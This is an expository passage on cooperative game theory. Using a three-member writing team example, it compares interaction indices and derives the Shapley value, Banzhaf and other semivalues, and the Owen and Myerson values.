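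This objection is right about the field, and the same kind of rescaling works for any value function based on multiplication. It fails for the article. Suppose some rescaling made the article's values additive while keeping higher scores above lower ones. A, B and C would then have fixed amounts a, b and c. B alone scores 40 and C alone scores 10, so b must be greater than c. But A and B together score 50 while A and C together score 80, so a + b must be less than a + c, which makes b less than c. These conditions contradict each other, so no such rescaling exists. Any increasing rescaling would keep C below B when each works alone and above B when each works with A.

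Increasing rescalings also can't remove a change of sign. Suppose each of two medicines lowers a fever when taken alone, but the second makes the patient worse if they have already taken the first. On an additive scale, the second medicine would have the same effect in both cases. No increasing rescaling can achieve this, because it can change the size of an effect but not whether it is a gain or a loss.

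A table can contain neither kind of reversal and still have no scale that makes it additive. Researchers showed this in probability theory, where the same problem arises. The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of its outcomes, so one can ask which rankings of events by likelihood could have come from probabilities. Bruno de Finetti proposed the natural condition that adding the same new outcomes to two events should never change which is likelier. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) recounts that he conjectured this was enough to guarantee that a ranking could have come from probabilities, and that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found a counterexample with five outcomes in 1959.

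In groups of five or more, an additive scale may be impossible even if no two coalitions swap places in the ranking when the same people join both. *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011) notes that there are no such cases with fewer than five members. So in groups of up to four whose members always help and whose coalitions never tie, an additive scale exists unless such a swap occurs.

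Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found the exact condition for a ranking of coalitions to fit fixed individual amounts, which *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (2011) states in terms of trades. If each person appears as often in one list of coalitions as in another, fixed amounts give both lists the same total, so the coalitions in one list can't all outrank their counterparts in the other. The article fails this test with two coalitions in each list. B alone outranks C alone, and A and C together outrank A and B, although each list includes every person once.

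The objection is partly right. Rescaling can't make the article additive, but it can change which members count as complements. If we raise every score to the fourth power, A and B become complements when nobody else is present, because 50⁴ is more than 40⁴ + 40⁴. If we take square roots, A and C become substitutes, because they score about 8.9 together, which is less than 6.3 + 3.2. But no increasing rescaling can change the fact that A adds more to C than to B. A takes C from 10 to 80 and B from 40 to 50, and the second range lies inside the first.

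Economists have a weaker version of supermodularity, which *Nash equilibria of quasisupermodular games* (2024) describes as a generalisation that holds on every increasing scale if it holds on one. Roughly, if adding some members improves a small coalition, adding them must also improve a larger one. *A Note on Ordinal Submodularity* (2026) discusses the mirror image, in which members who don't help a small coalition can't help a larger one either. In the article everyone always helps, so it passes both tests, and we can't learn from either who works well with whom. The tests are useful only when some members do no good or do harm.

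Whether to rescale depends on what the numbers are used for. If the magazine earns a dollar for each point, the extra 30 points from pairing A with C are worth 30 dollars, and it doesn't matter to the owner that they would shrink on another scale. Readers' ratings have no natural unit, so a claim that two people are complements is weaker than a claim that their ranking reverses. The same caution applies to interactions measured among microbes and in human teams.

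### One number for each pair

Two members have a separate second difference for each context they could both join. In a group of twenty, that makes 262,144 numbers for each pair. The *interaction index* averages these numbers, giving equal total weight to each context size, from nobody else to everyone else, and dividing that weight equally among the contexts of that size. Fujimoto and colleagues trace the index to the game theorist Guillermo Owen and note that Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later.

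With three people there are only two contexts for each pair, so each counts for half:

- A and B: (−30 − 60) / 2 = −45
- A and C: (30 + 0) / 2 = 15
- B and C: (30 + 0) / 2 = 15

The index can also be read as the effect of one member's presence on the other's Shapley value. A's average contribution over the orders in which A and C could join is 10 if B is always on the team and 55 if B never is, a difference of −45.

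In *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, Roubens and Grabisch (1999) showed that only this index meets all five of the following requirements. If two performance measures are added together, the interactions should add too. A dummy should interact with nobody. Members' names should make no difference. Individual scores should be Shapley values. Finally, a pair's interaction should equal the effect of one member's presence on the other's score, as in the calculation for A and B. This last requirement determines every interaction once the individual scores are known. Fujimoto and colleagues call the requirement "tailor-made" and derive the index from other conditions.

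The 15 for A and C is an average that matches neither of their two contexts. The index can even be zero when members interact in every context. This happens with the pass mark of 45, which any two of the three people can reach together. A and B have a second difference of 1 when nobody else is present, because each needs the other, and −1 when C is present, because either of them is then enough. The average is 0, as it is for the other two pairs. Dhamdhere and colleagues use this kind of majority rule to criticise the index, since the outcome depends entirely on who joins whom.

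### What later measures preserve

Dhamdhere and colleagues also object that the older index's values don't sum to the group's total. The individual Shapley values already account for the article's full 90 points, so the pair figures should sum to zero, but they sum to −15. The index gives each pair its own dividend plus half of the three-person dividend of −30, so across the three pairs it counts that dividend one and a half times.

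Their replacement, the *Shapley-Taylor index*, divides the three-person dividend equally among the three pairs, adding −10 to each. This gives −40 for A and B, 20 for A and C, and 20 for B and C. If the analysis stops at pairs, the individual figures are the solo scores of 40, 40 and 10, and all six figures now add up to 90.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, argue that this puts too much of the larger coalitions' effects into the pair figures and ignores them in the individual ones. Their own index consists of the individual and pair figures whose sums come closest to the values of all the coalitions while matching the full group's value exactly. For the article, it gives 45, 45 and 15 to the individuals, −45 to the pair A and B, and 15 to each of the other pairs. The older index gives the same pair figures here, but the two indices can give different ones in groups of four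 or more.

Each method gets some values wrong, because six figures can't reproduce seven freely chosen values. Shapley-Taylor gets every solo score right and puts every pair 10 points too low. Faith-Shap puts each solo score 5 points too high and each pair 5 points too low. Faith-Shap's total squared error is half as large, but it would give the wrong score to an editor who wanted to know what A could do alone.

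The choice of interaction index can affect whether people appear to help or hinder each other. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, eleven people work on a task that needs at least two. Each person contributes 1 unit, and each pair loses 0.1 through friction, so two people produce 1.9 and all eleven produce 5.5. For any pair, the older interaction index is 0, Shapley-Taylor gives 0.1 and Faith-Shap gives about −0.09.

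Tsai and colleagues consider the negative figure correct because it is close to the friction between two members. That is reasonable if the team will always be large. But two members on their own are complements, since neither can start the task alone. Faith-Shap also credits each individual with 0.95, although a person working alone produces nothing. Which index is better depends on whether the team might ever shrink to one or two people.

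Rahwan and colleagues instead ask whether a particular coalition does better or worse than its members' usual performance would suggest. They imagine two groups of three schoolchildren, with each group scoring 70. One consists of shy friends who rarely contribute much in other groups, and the other of natural leaders who usually do well but argue when together. A teacher would see positive synergy in the first group and negative synergy in the second.

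A member's average impact is the average of its Shapley values across all the coalitions that contain it, treating each coalition as a complete group. A and B each have an average impact of 37.5, and C has 22.5. A coalition's synergy is its value minus the sum of its members' average impacts. A and C score 80 together, compared with an expected 60, so their synergy is 20. A and B have a synergy of −25. The full team scores 90, compared with an expected 97.5, so its synergy is −7.5.

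Rahwan and colleagues prove that this is the only measure with all of these properties: subtracting the synergies leaves an additive value function, a member who never affects performance never affects synergy, and the synergies of all the coalitions sum to zero. Strangely, the last property means that a person working alone can have synergy, and C's is −12.5. If two people achieve nothing separately and 100 together, their synergy as a pair is 50, and each of them has a synergy of −25 alone. These figures make sense as departures from an average, but not as measures of how well people work together.

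| Measure | A and B | A and C | A alone | C alone | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend | −30 | 30 | 40 | 10 | every value, if the full team's −30 is included |
| Interaction index | −45 | 15 | Shapley value | Shapley value | the average effect of one member on the other's contribution |
| Shapley-Taylor | −40 | 20 | 40 | 10 | solo scores and the team's total |
| Faith-Shap | −45 | 15 | 45 | 15 | the team's total, with the closest fit to the rest |
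| Synergy value | −25 | 20 | 2.5 | −12.5 | departures from members' average impact |

Working backwards from the individual and pair figures alone can give the wrong group scores. The Faith-Shap figures, for example, would imply that A scores 45 alone and that A and B score 45 + 45 − 45 = 45 together. A would then add nothing to B, but A's true contribution is 10.

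## How contributions are averaged into one score

A's four contributions to the article range from 10 to 70 points, depending on the context. An owner ranking the staff needs one number per person, and a researcher comparing twenty predictors, each with half a million contexts, needs one number per predictor. The contributions are usually averaged, which requires deciding how much weight to give each context.

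### Averaging over orders of arrival

Shapley's method is to imagine the members arriving one at a time, in every possible order. Each newcomer gets credit for the change in value on arrival. The *Shapley value* is a member's average credit over all the orders, of which three people have six:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 40 | 10 | 40 |
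| B, A, C | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| C, A, B | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The contributions in each order add up to 90, because the group's value starts at 0 and ends at 90. Their averages therefore also add up to 90. The orders only determine which coalition each member joins, and a coalition's value still depends only on who is in it.

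Listing the orders is wasteful. Twenty members can arrive in about 2.4 quintillion orders, but A adds the same 10 points to B and C whichever of them came first, so we can count how often each context occurs instead. Let S be a context with s members in a group of n. For member i to arrive just after exactly those members, they must come first, in any of s! orders, and the remaining n − s − 1 members must come after i, in any of (n − s − 1)! orders. Dividing by the n! possible orders gives the weight on that context, and the Shapley value is the weighted sum over all contexts S that i could join:

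φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

In a group of three, the weights are 1/3 for working alone, 1/6 for joining each of the other two, and 1/3 for joining both. For A this gives

(1/3 × 40) + (1/6 × 10) + (1/6 × 70) + (1/3 × 10) = 30

Seiler, Mase and Owen (2022), in *What makes you unique?*, write the weights in a form that is easier to interpret. Every context size gets the same total weight, 1/n, and the contexts of that size share it equally. So one can average a member's contributions within each size first and then average the results:

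| Number of others present | A's average contribution | C's average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 40 |
| Average | 30 | 30 |

A and C have the same score, but A adds most in small teams and C adds most in large ones. A's contribution is also less predictable. A adds 10 in half of the orders, 40 in a third and 70 in the rest, while C adds 40 in two thirds of the orders and 10 in the rest. The standard deviation is about 22 points for A and 14 for C. Neither ever adds exactly 30. An analyst who has calculated the Shapley value already has the figures needed to work out this spread, so reporting it takes little extra work.

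### Four conditions that only one score meets

Shapley did not rest the case on the story about arrivals. His 1953 paper, *A value for n-person games*, began from the observation that game theory assumes players can evaluate any prospect they face, and that one such prospect is having to play a game. He listed properties that an evaluation should have and proved that only one evaluation has them all. Seiler and colleagues give the modern version, with four conditions:

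- *Efficiency*: the members' scores add up to the value of the full group.
- *Symmetry*: two members have equal scores if they add the same amount as each other to every coalition that contains neither.
- *Null player*: a member who adds nothing to any coalition scores 0.
- *Additivity*: if we add two value functions together, coalition by coalition, each member's score in the combined game is the sum of their scores in the two separate games.

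The proof uses the dividends from the previous section. For each coalition T, imagine a simple game in which a coalition is worth T's dividend if it includes everyone in T, and 0 otherwise. Adding these simple games together gives back the original value function. In each one, the first three conditions leave no choice about the scores. People outside T add nothing, so they score 0. People in T are interchangeable, so they score the same. The scores must add up to the dividend, so each person in T gets an equal share of it. Additivity then requires us to sum the shares:

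| Simple game | Dividend | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A and B | −30 | −15 | −15 | 0 |
| A and C | 30 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| B and C | 30 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| A, B and C | −30 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Total | 90 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

At most one score can therefore meet all four conditions. The average over orders meets them, so it is the only score that does. From the table, the Shapley value can also be interpreted as dividing each dividend equally among the members who produce it together.

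*On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (Dubey, 1975) recounts that Shapley's original theorem covered only games in which coalitions never lose by merging. The article example is not such a game, because A and B score 40 each alone but only 50 together. The argument above works for any value function, but it applies the conditions to some odd games, such as one worth −30 when A and B are both present. It is not obvious why anyone should care how to score such a game.

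Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, largely answered this objection. To fix a game's scores, an analyst need only accept the conditions for games made by adding and subtracting its own *subgames*, in which only certain members' presence counts. The odd game for A and B is made from the article's subgames in this way. It is the subgame in which only A and B count, minus the subgames for A and for B, which gives 50 − 40 − 40 = −30 when both are present.

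### Whether the conditions suit measurement

A magazine sharing 90 dollars among A, B and C must pay out exactly 90, so efficiency is a natural condition. Measures of importance don't have to add up to a fixed total. The leave-one-out contributions of 10, 10 and 40 add up to only 60, yet each accurately measures what the article would lose without that member. Weber's *Probabilistic values for games* (1988) distinguishes distributing wealth fairly from helping someone assess their prospects, and connects efficiency with the first.

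Efficiency is still convenient because people can compare each score with the total. But the claim that A produced a third of the article depends on the decision to make the scores add up to 90. When the empty coalition has a nonzero value, as it did when freelancers filled the empty places, the scores add up to the full group's improvement over that value.

Symmetry depends only on what the value function records, so A and B get the same score even if B worked twice as long or the magazine spent a year training A. This is acceptable if the score is read as a measure of performance, not of effort or merit. The *weighted Shapley value* drops the symmetry condition by giving members fixed weights and dividing each dividend in proportion to them. A larger weight can lower a member's score, because the member takes a larger share of the negative dividends as well as the positive ones. If A has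 a weight of 2 and the others have 1, A's score falls from 30 to 25, B's rises to 37.5, and C's falls to 27.5.

The null-player condition rules out giving a share to members who add nothing. With the pass mark of 30, either writer is enough and C never affects the result, so C's Shapley value is 0 while A and B have 1/2 each. Nowak and Radzik proposed a *solidarity value*, in which someone who joins a coalition gets the average of what all its members, including the newcomer, add to it. C then scores 1/6, and A and B score 5/12 each. Béal, Rémila and Solal (2013) describe a family of rules that includes the Shapley value, the solidarity value and equal division. Researchers can tell these rules apart largely by which special kind of member gets a fixed payoff. In the Shapley value, the null player gets nothing. This is hard to dispute if the aim is to measure the difference each member made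 to performance, since C made none on this measure. A team sharing a bonus might reasonably prefer one of the other rules.

Additivity is the hardest condition to defend. Luce and Raiffa objected in *Games and Decisions* (1957) that people may not play a combined game as if it were two separate ones. The combined game has its own structure and may lead to different bargains, so its value to a player need not equal the sum of the two separate games' values. Osborne and Rubinstein wrote in *A Course in Game Theory* (1994) that the condition is mathematically convenient but hard to justify.

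This objection is strong when the score forecasts what players will get by bargaining, but weaker when the value function measures past performance. Suppose readers mark an article separately for style and accuracy, and its score is the total. In every context, what A adds to the total is then what A adds to style plus what A adds to accuracy. Any average with fixed weights preserves this sum.

Seiler and colleagues also rely on the additivity of the Shapley value. They measure how much each item in a person's record, such as age or race, helps single that person out in a data set. The value of a set of items is the number of times that knowing them halves the list of people the record could belong to. Additivity means that averaging an item's scores over many people gives the same result as averaging those people's value functions and then scoring the item.

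It is still unclear whether the summary should be an average with fixed weights. An owner who wants to know what difference a person typically makes might prefer the median over the six orders, which is 25 for A, 25 for B and 40 for C. The median is not additive, but it is a sensible description of the same data. These three medians happen to add up to 90, but with the pass mark of 85, which only the full team reaches, everyone's median is 0 even though the article passes.

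Additivity also needs rewording for games in which every coalition either passes or fails, because adding two such games can give a coalition a value of 2. Game theorists replace the sum with two new games. In one, a coalition passes if it would pass either original game, and in the other, it passes only if it would pass both. Each member's scores in the new games must have the same total as their scores in the originals. For example, suppose one editor-in-chief accepts an article only if A and C worked on it, and another only if B and C did. A coalition needs C and a writer to satisfy at least one editor, as with the pass mark of 75, and needs all three people to satisfy both.

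| Who must accept the article | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first editor-in-chief | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| The second editor-in-chief | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| At least one of them | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Both of them | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The first two rows and the last two both add up to 1/2 for A, 1/2 for B and 1 for C.

### Young's theorem

Peyton Young's *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (1982) drops additivity. It keeps efficiency and symmetry, and replaces the other two conditions with *strong monotonicity*, which requires that a member's score not fall if the game changes so that the member's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. The Shapley value is the only score that meets these three conditions. Young published the result in a journal in 1985.

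If a member makes the same marginal contributions in two games, then under strong monotonicity neither score can be lower than the other, so the scores must be equal. The score can therefore depend only on the member's own marginal contributions. As Young points out, the proof uses only this consequence of monotonicity. Young stated the theorem for games in which coalitions never lose by merging, but the reasoning also works in the article's setting.

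We first reduce the game to the dividends that involve A, which are 40 for A alone, −30 for A and B, 30 for A and C, and −30 for all three. A still adds 40, 10, 70 and 10 in the four contexts, so A's score is the same as in the original game. The full team is now worth only 10. If we can find B's and C's scores in this reduced game, efficiency will give us A's.

B's contributions come only from the two dividends of −30, so we can ignore the 40 for A alone and the 30 for A and C when scoring B. That leaves a game worth −60 to the full team. In this game, C shares only in the three-person dividend, so C must score the same as in a game with that dividend alone, where symmetry and efficiency give everyone −10. A and B are interchangeable in this game and split the remaining −50 equally, so B scores −25.

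C's contributions come from two dividends, the 30 it shares with A and the −30 shared by all three. In a game with only these two dividends, the full team is worth 0. By the same reasoning, B scores −10 in this game, so the scores of A and C must add up to 10. They split this equally, so C scores 5.

In the reduced game, B scores −25, C scores 5 and the total is 10. A must therefore score 10 + 25 − 5 = 30, which is the Shapley value. We get this result without adding the scores of separate games.

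Young's condition assumes that a member's score should depend only on what that member adds. Suppose B and C learn to work together better, which adds 6 points to every coalition that contains them both and raises the full team's score to 96. A adds as much to each coalition as before, so A's score must stay at 30, and B and C share the gain. Dividing the total equally would raise A's score to 32. Young's condition is the right one here for measuring contribution, but a firm that shares its profits has decided that people should benefit when their colleagues improve.

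Young also notes that Shapley's conditions imply that a score depends only on the member's own contributions. If a member makes the same contributions in two games, that member is a null player in the game formed by subtracting one from the other, and so scores 0 there. By additivity, the member's scores in the two games must be equal. Young therefore reaches the same conclusion as Shapley from a weaker assumption.

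Young's theorem still requires efficiency, meaning that members' scores must add up to the full group's value. It excludes the leave-one-out contribution and the median marginal contribution only because they don't always meet this requirement. Both depend only on the member's own marginal contributions, never fall when those contributions rise, and treat interchangeable members alike. The theorem therefore gives someone who is measuring importance and has no total to divide little reason to prefer the Shapley value.

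Basteck and Huettner (2023) keep efficiency, symmetry and the null-player condition but replace additivity with protection against manipulation. They require that no coalition can raise its members' total score by shifting value among its own subcoalitions or by performing worse. Again, only the Shapley value meets all the conditions. For example, if A and C moved 6 points from C's solo score to A's, A's Shapley value would rise by 3 and C's would fall by 3, so their total would not change. This is a good reason to use the Shapley value for people who report their own results and share a payment, but a weaker one for genes or predictors, which can't misreport anything.

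### Equal weight on every context

If we drop efficiency, we can use other weights. The best-known alternative comes from the study of voting. Suppose three districts have 45, 45 and 10 votes on a council, and a motion needs 51. Any two districts can pass it, so the smallest has as much influence as either of the others. Weber (1979) uses this example in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games* to show why votes are a poor measure of power, and notes that American courts had become willing to accept formal measures of power in cases about local representation.

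The lawyer John Banzhaf devised one such measure, the *Banzhaf value*, which averages a member's marginal contributions with equal weight on every context. A scores (40 + 10 + 70 + 10) / 4 = 32.5, and so does B. C scores (10 + 40 + 40 + 40) / 4 = 32.5. The three scores total 97.5, although the article scores only 90.

The extra 7.5 points come from how the two methods split dividends. Both give each member of a pair half of the pair's dividend. But the Shapley value gives each of three people a third of their joint dividend, while the Banzhaf value gives each a quarter. For A, B and C that dividend is −30, so the Banzhaf value leaves 7.5 points of the loss unassigned. If the dividend were positive, the scores would add up to less than 90.

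| Score for A | Weight on nobody | Weight on B | Weight on C | Weight on B and C | A | C | Total for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 97.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 40 | 60 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf weights are similar in a group of three, but they diverge as the group grows. Most contexts in a large group are of middling size. In a group of twenty, contexts with 7 to 12 other people get 83% of the Banzhaf weight and 30% of the Shapley weight. The two extremes, working alone and joining everyone else, together get about four millionths of the Banzhaf weight and 10% of the Shapley weight. So a member who is valuable only as the last to join a team of twenty has a Banzhaf value close to zero.

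### Semivalues and the chance that others are present

In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) worked out which scores remain possible when efficiency is not required. They defined a *semivalue* as any score with four properties. It is linear (a slightly stronger form of additivity) and symmetric. In an additive game, where each member always adds a fixed amount, it gives each member that amount. In a game where no coalition ever loses by gaining members, it gives nobody a negative score.

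In a group of a given size, a semivalue is a weighted average of marginal contributions, in which a context's weight depends only on how many people are in it. No weight can be negative. If a coalition wins only when it has more than k members, a newcomer makes a difference only by joining exactly k others. A negative weight on contexts of size k would then give everyone a negative score, even though nobody ever does any harm.

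Dubey and colleagues also required the score to work for groups of every size, so that adding a null player changes nobody else's score. This links the weights used for groups of different sizes. In a pair, for example, the Shapley value puts a weight of 1/2 on working alone. If a third person who never affects the result joins, that weight splits into 1/3 for working alone and 1/6 for working with the newcomer.

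To score a member, suppose that each of the other members is present with the same probability t, independently of the rest. The member's expected contribution is then a semivalue that meets this requirement, and every other such semivalue is a mixture of these for different values of t.

| Chance that each other person is present | A and B each score | C scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 |
| 1/4 | 38.1 | 23.1 |
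| 1/2 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| 3/4 | 23.1 | 38.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 40 |

The first row gives the solo scores, the middle row the Banzhaf values and the last row the leave-one-out contributions. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every t between 0 and 1. A and C tie on both the Shapley and the Banzhaf value because both methods weight small and large contexts evenly, and A's pattern across context sizes is the reverse of C's. A semivalue that gives more weight to small contexts ranks A above C, and one that gives more weight to large contexts reverses the order.

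Weber interprets t as a time of arrival. If the other members arrive at random moments between 0 and 1 and A arrives at time t, each of them has a probability t of being there already. The Shapley value assumes that A is equally likely to arrive at any moment. The Banzhaf value assumes that A arrives at exactly 1/2, and it assumes the same of B and C when we score them. Weber objects that the Banzhaf value combines beliefs that could not all be true, because people who arrive one after another can't all arrive in the middle. Weber also shows that the Shapley value is the only semivalue based on consistent expectations.

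The inconsistency causes problems when analysts rescale Banzhaf values to add up to 1, as they usually did in the applications Weber had seen. In one of Weber's examples, three large voters have 40, 30 and 20 votes, a huge number of tiny voters hold 10 votes between them, and a motion needs 55. The rescaled scores give almost all the power to the tiny voters. If the largest voter gives the tiny voters a very small share of its votes, each of the three large voters then has about a third of the power, so the largest voter appears to gain power by giving votes away.

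The original scores change sensibly: the gift lowers the largest voter's Banzhaf value from 5/8 to 1/2 and raises the other two from 3/8 to 1/2. The strange result comes from dividing by the total. Before the gift, the second and third voters' votes plus half of the tiny voters' votes come to exactly 55, so each tiny voter has a small but appreciable chance of being decisive, and there are so many of them that their combined score far exceeds everyone else's. Weber treats the example as evidence against the Banzhaf value in weighted voting. It is a stronger argument against rescaling than against the Banzhaf value, since each unrescaled score still correctly measures one voter's chance of being decisive.

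### What the weights assume

Symmetry still requires a semivalue to give all contexts of the same size equal weight, so A's work with B must count as much as A's work with C, even if A and B never work together. Weber's *probabilistic values* remove this restriction. For each member, the analyst can choose any nonnegative weights that add up to 1, such as the probabilities that the member will join each context. *A Note on Multinomial Probabilistic Values* describes semivalues as the probabilistic values that ignore members' names, and the Shapley value as the only efficient semivalue.

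Suppose the magazine's records show that A works with C on 60% of articles, with both colleagues on 30%, and alone on 10%. A's expected contribution to an article is then

(0.6 × 70) + (0.3 × 10) + (0.1 × 40) = 49

This is well above A's Shapley value of 30, which gives A's best partnership only a sixth of the weight. If the owner expects the same pattern of work next year, 49 is the better estimate of what A will add, but it depends on percentages that no axiom could supply.

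Probabilistic values don't generally add up to the group's total, but they do if everyone's probabilities come from the same set of arrival orders. If C always arrives last and the two writers, A and B, are equally likely to arrive first, C scores 40 and the writers each score 25, the average of 40 and 10. These scores add up to the group's total of 90 because the members' contributions add up to 90 in each order.

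A decision about the current team, such as whether to let one person go, depends only on what that person adds to the rest of the team, and the leave-one-out contribution gives all the weight to that context. The Shapley and Banzhaf values suit cases in which nobody knows which teams will form. The Shapley value treats every team size as equally likely, while the Banzhaf value treats every team as equally likely. In a group of twenty, the Shapley value therefore assigns a member a chance of working alone that is more than 26,000 times as high as the Banzhaf value does.

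## Why the average still depends on the reference group

A's Shapley value of 30 is an average over the contexts that B and C can form. If B had never joined the magazine, A would have only two contexts, working alone and joining C, and would score 55, the average of 40 and 70. C would score 25, the average of 10 and 40. Once B joins, all three score 30, even though A's writing and C's editing haven't changed.

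The *reference group* is the set of members from which an analyst draws the contexts. Each row of this table uses the same value function with a different reference group:

| Reference group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 25 | 25 | |
| A and C | 55 | | 25 |
| B and C | | 55 | 25 |
| A, B and C | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Adding B changes A's and C's scores and how they compare. A scores more than twice as much as C without B, but they tie when B is included.

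Changing the weights in the average doesn't remove its dependence on the reference group. When B joins A and C, A's Banzhaf value falls from 55 to 32.5 and A's leave-one-out contribution falls from 70 to 10. The solo score is the only semivalue that never changes with the reference group, because it is based only on what the member achieves alone.

A loses points when B joins because this adds two dividends that involve A, −30 for A and B and −30 for all three members. A takes half of the first and a third of the second, for a total change of −15 − 10 = −25. A newcomer who is a dummy doesn't change anyone else's score, because they share no dividends with other members.

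### Balanced contributions

B takes the same shares of those two dividends as A does, so A's arrival must change B's score by the same amount. B's score falls by 25, from 55 in a group with C to 30 once A joins. B and C also change each other's scores equally. B's score rises from 25 to 30 when C joins A and B, and C's rises from 25 to 30 when B joins A and C.

Myerson, in *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules* (1980), called this property *balanced contributions*. If φᵢ(N) is member i's score when the reference group is N, the condition for any two members i and j is

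φᵢ(N) − φᵢ(N without j) = φⱼ(N) − φⱼ(N without i)

Only the Shapley value satisfies this condition and also adds up to the group's total, in every group and every subgroup. The article shows why. Alone, A must score 40 and C must score 10. As a pair, they share 80 and must gain equally over their scores alone, so A scores 55 and C scores 25. By the same reasoning, B scores 55 and C scores 25 when they are paired, and A and B score 25 each when they are paired. In the full group, A's score minus 55 must equal B's score minus 55, so A and B tie. A's score minus 25 must equal C's score minus 25, so A and C tie too. The three scores add up to 90, so each is 30.

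Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2025), in *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities*, consider this a better foundation than additivity, which they find technically attractive but less plausible as a standard of fairness. Myerson justified it by the common idea that two people who cooperate should gain equally from doing so, which is an argument about payment. For someone measuring importance, the result mainly shows that a member's score can change even when their work does not. When B arrives, A's score falls by 25 points, although A's work is no worse and the article improves from 80 to 90. The score falls because the average now includes contexts in which B has already covered A's material.

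The other members' scores can depend on whether B leaves the group or is only left off the list of people being scored. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 1989 that the Shapley value has a consistency property, which Casajus and colleagues restate. Suppose B still works with any coalition that forms, and we subtract the score B would have in that coalition from what it produces. A and B produce 50 and B's score is 25, so A is now worth 25. B and C produce 80 and B's score is 55, so C is also worth 25. All three produce 90 and B's score is 30, so A and C together are worth 60. The Shapley value of this two-person game is 30 for each of them, as before. An analyst can therefore leave B out of the report without changing the other scores, provided the calculation still accounts for B's work.

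A rival that stays in the market still affects the numbers after an analyst drops it from the game. Casajus and colleagues give the example of four identical firms selling the same product. If three of them merge and the fourth keeps selling, the merged firm earns 16. If the fourth did not exist, the merged firm would be a monopoly and earn 36. Both figures describe "the three firms without the fourth".

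### Members who belong to teams

The Shapley value averages over every order of arrival, including orders that would never occur. For instance, staff may belong to departments and work mostly within them.

The simplest response is to score each team separately. Aumann and Drèze proved in *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures* (1974) that this is the only method in which each team's scores add up to that team's own value and Shapley's other three conditions still hold. If A and B form one team and C another, A and B score 25 each and C scores 10. If A and C form a team instead, A scores 55, C scores 25, and B scores 40.

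In this method, A's score in a team with B does not depend on what A could achieve with C. That makes the score suitable for studying how A's present team works, but not for deciding whether A should move. Aumann and Drèze think it reasonable for people to cite outside opportunities when they negotiate shares within a team. In their example, professors who could earn more abroad stay because they prefer their own country, but may still mention foreign salaries when they negotiate at home. Everyone might agree to leave out how attached each professor is to home, because otherwise the most attached would earn least.

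Members may also have an interest in who counts as the group. In another example from the same paper, there are three people. One alone earns nothing, any two earn 8 together, and all three earn 9. Two of them can take 4 each, but if they include the third, equal division gives them 3 each. They therefore have a reason to leave the third out, even though the larger group produces more. With performance scores, anyone who can choose their own comparison group has a similar advantage.

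Guillermo Owen proposed a less drastic method in 1977, for teams that also work with one another. As Calvo and Gutiérrez (2013) describe it, the teams first play a game among themselves, and the members of each team then share what it obtained. The *Owen value* uses the Shapley value at both stages. Equivalently, it averages only over the orders in which the members of a team arrive one straight after another. If A and B are a team, four of the six orders remain:

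| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| C, A, B | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| Average | 32.5 | 32.5 | 25 |

In the two missing orders, C arrives between the writers and adds 40 each time, so leaving these orders out lowers C's average.

The dividend formula in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (He, Shan and Zhou, 2025) gives another explanation. It divides each dividend equally among the teams that took part in producing it, then divides each team's share equally among its members who took part. The −30 dividend for all three people previously lowered each person's score by 10. It now lowers the writers' combined score by 15 and C's score by 15, which accounts for C's loss of 5. The same would happen to anyone left outside the team. If A and C were the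 team instead, they would score 32.5 each and B would score 25.

Being a team helps A and B here only because the three-person dividend is negative. In *Applied cooperative game theory*, Wiese (2010) works through a game with the same structure as the article example with a pass mark of 75, where passing requires C and at least one writer. The dividend is negative in that game too, so treating the writers as a team raises their scores from 1/6 to 1/4 each and lowers C's from 2/3 to 1/2.

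The Owen value only partly treats A and B as inseparable. To divide the pair's 65 points between them, it still uses the score A gets alone and the score A gets with C. If A and B had never worked apart, nobody could observe those scores, and the data would be enough to assign the pair 65 points but not to divide them.

### Members connected by a network

Sometimes two people can cooperate only through a third. In earlier work, from 1977, Myerson represented this with a network of links between pairs of members. A coalition whose members are all connected, directly or through one another, has its usual value. Any other coalition splits into connected parts, and its value is the sum of their values. The *Myerson value* is the Shapley value of the resulting game.

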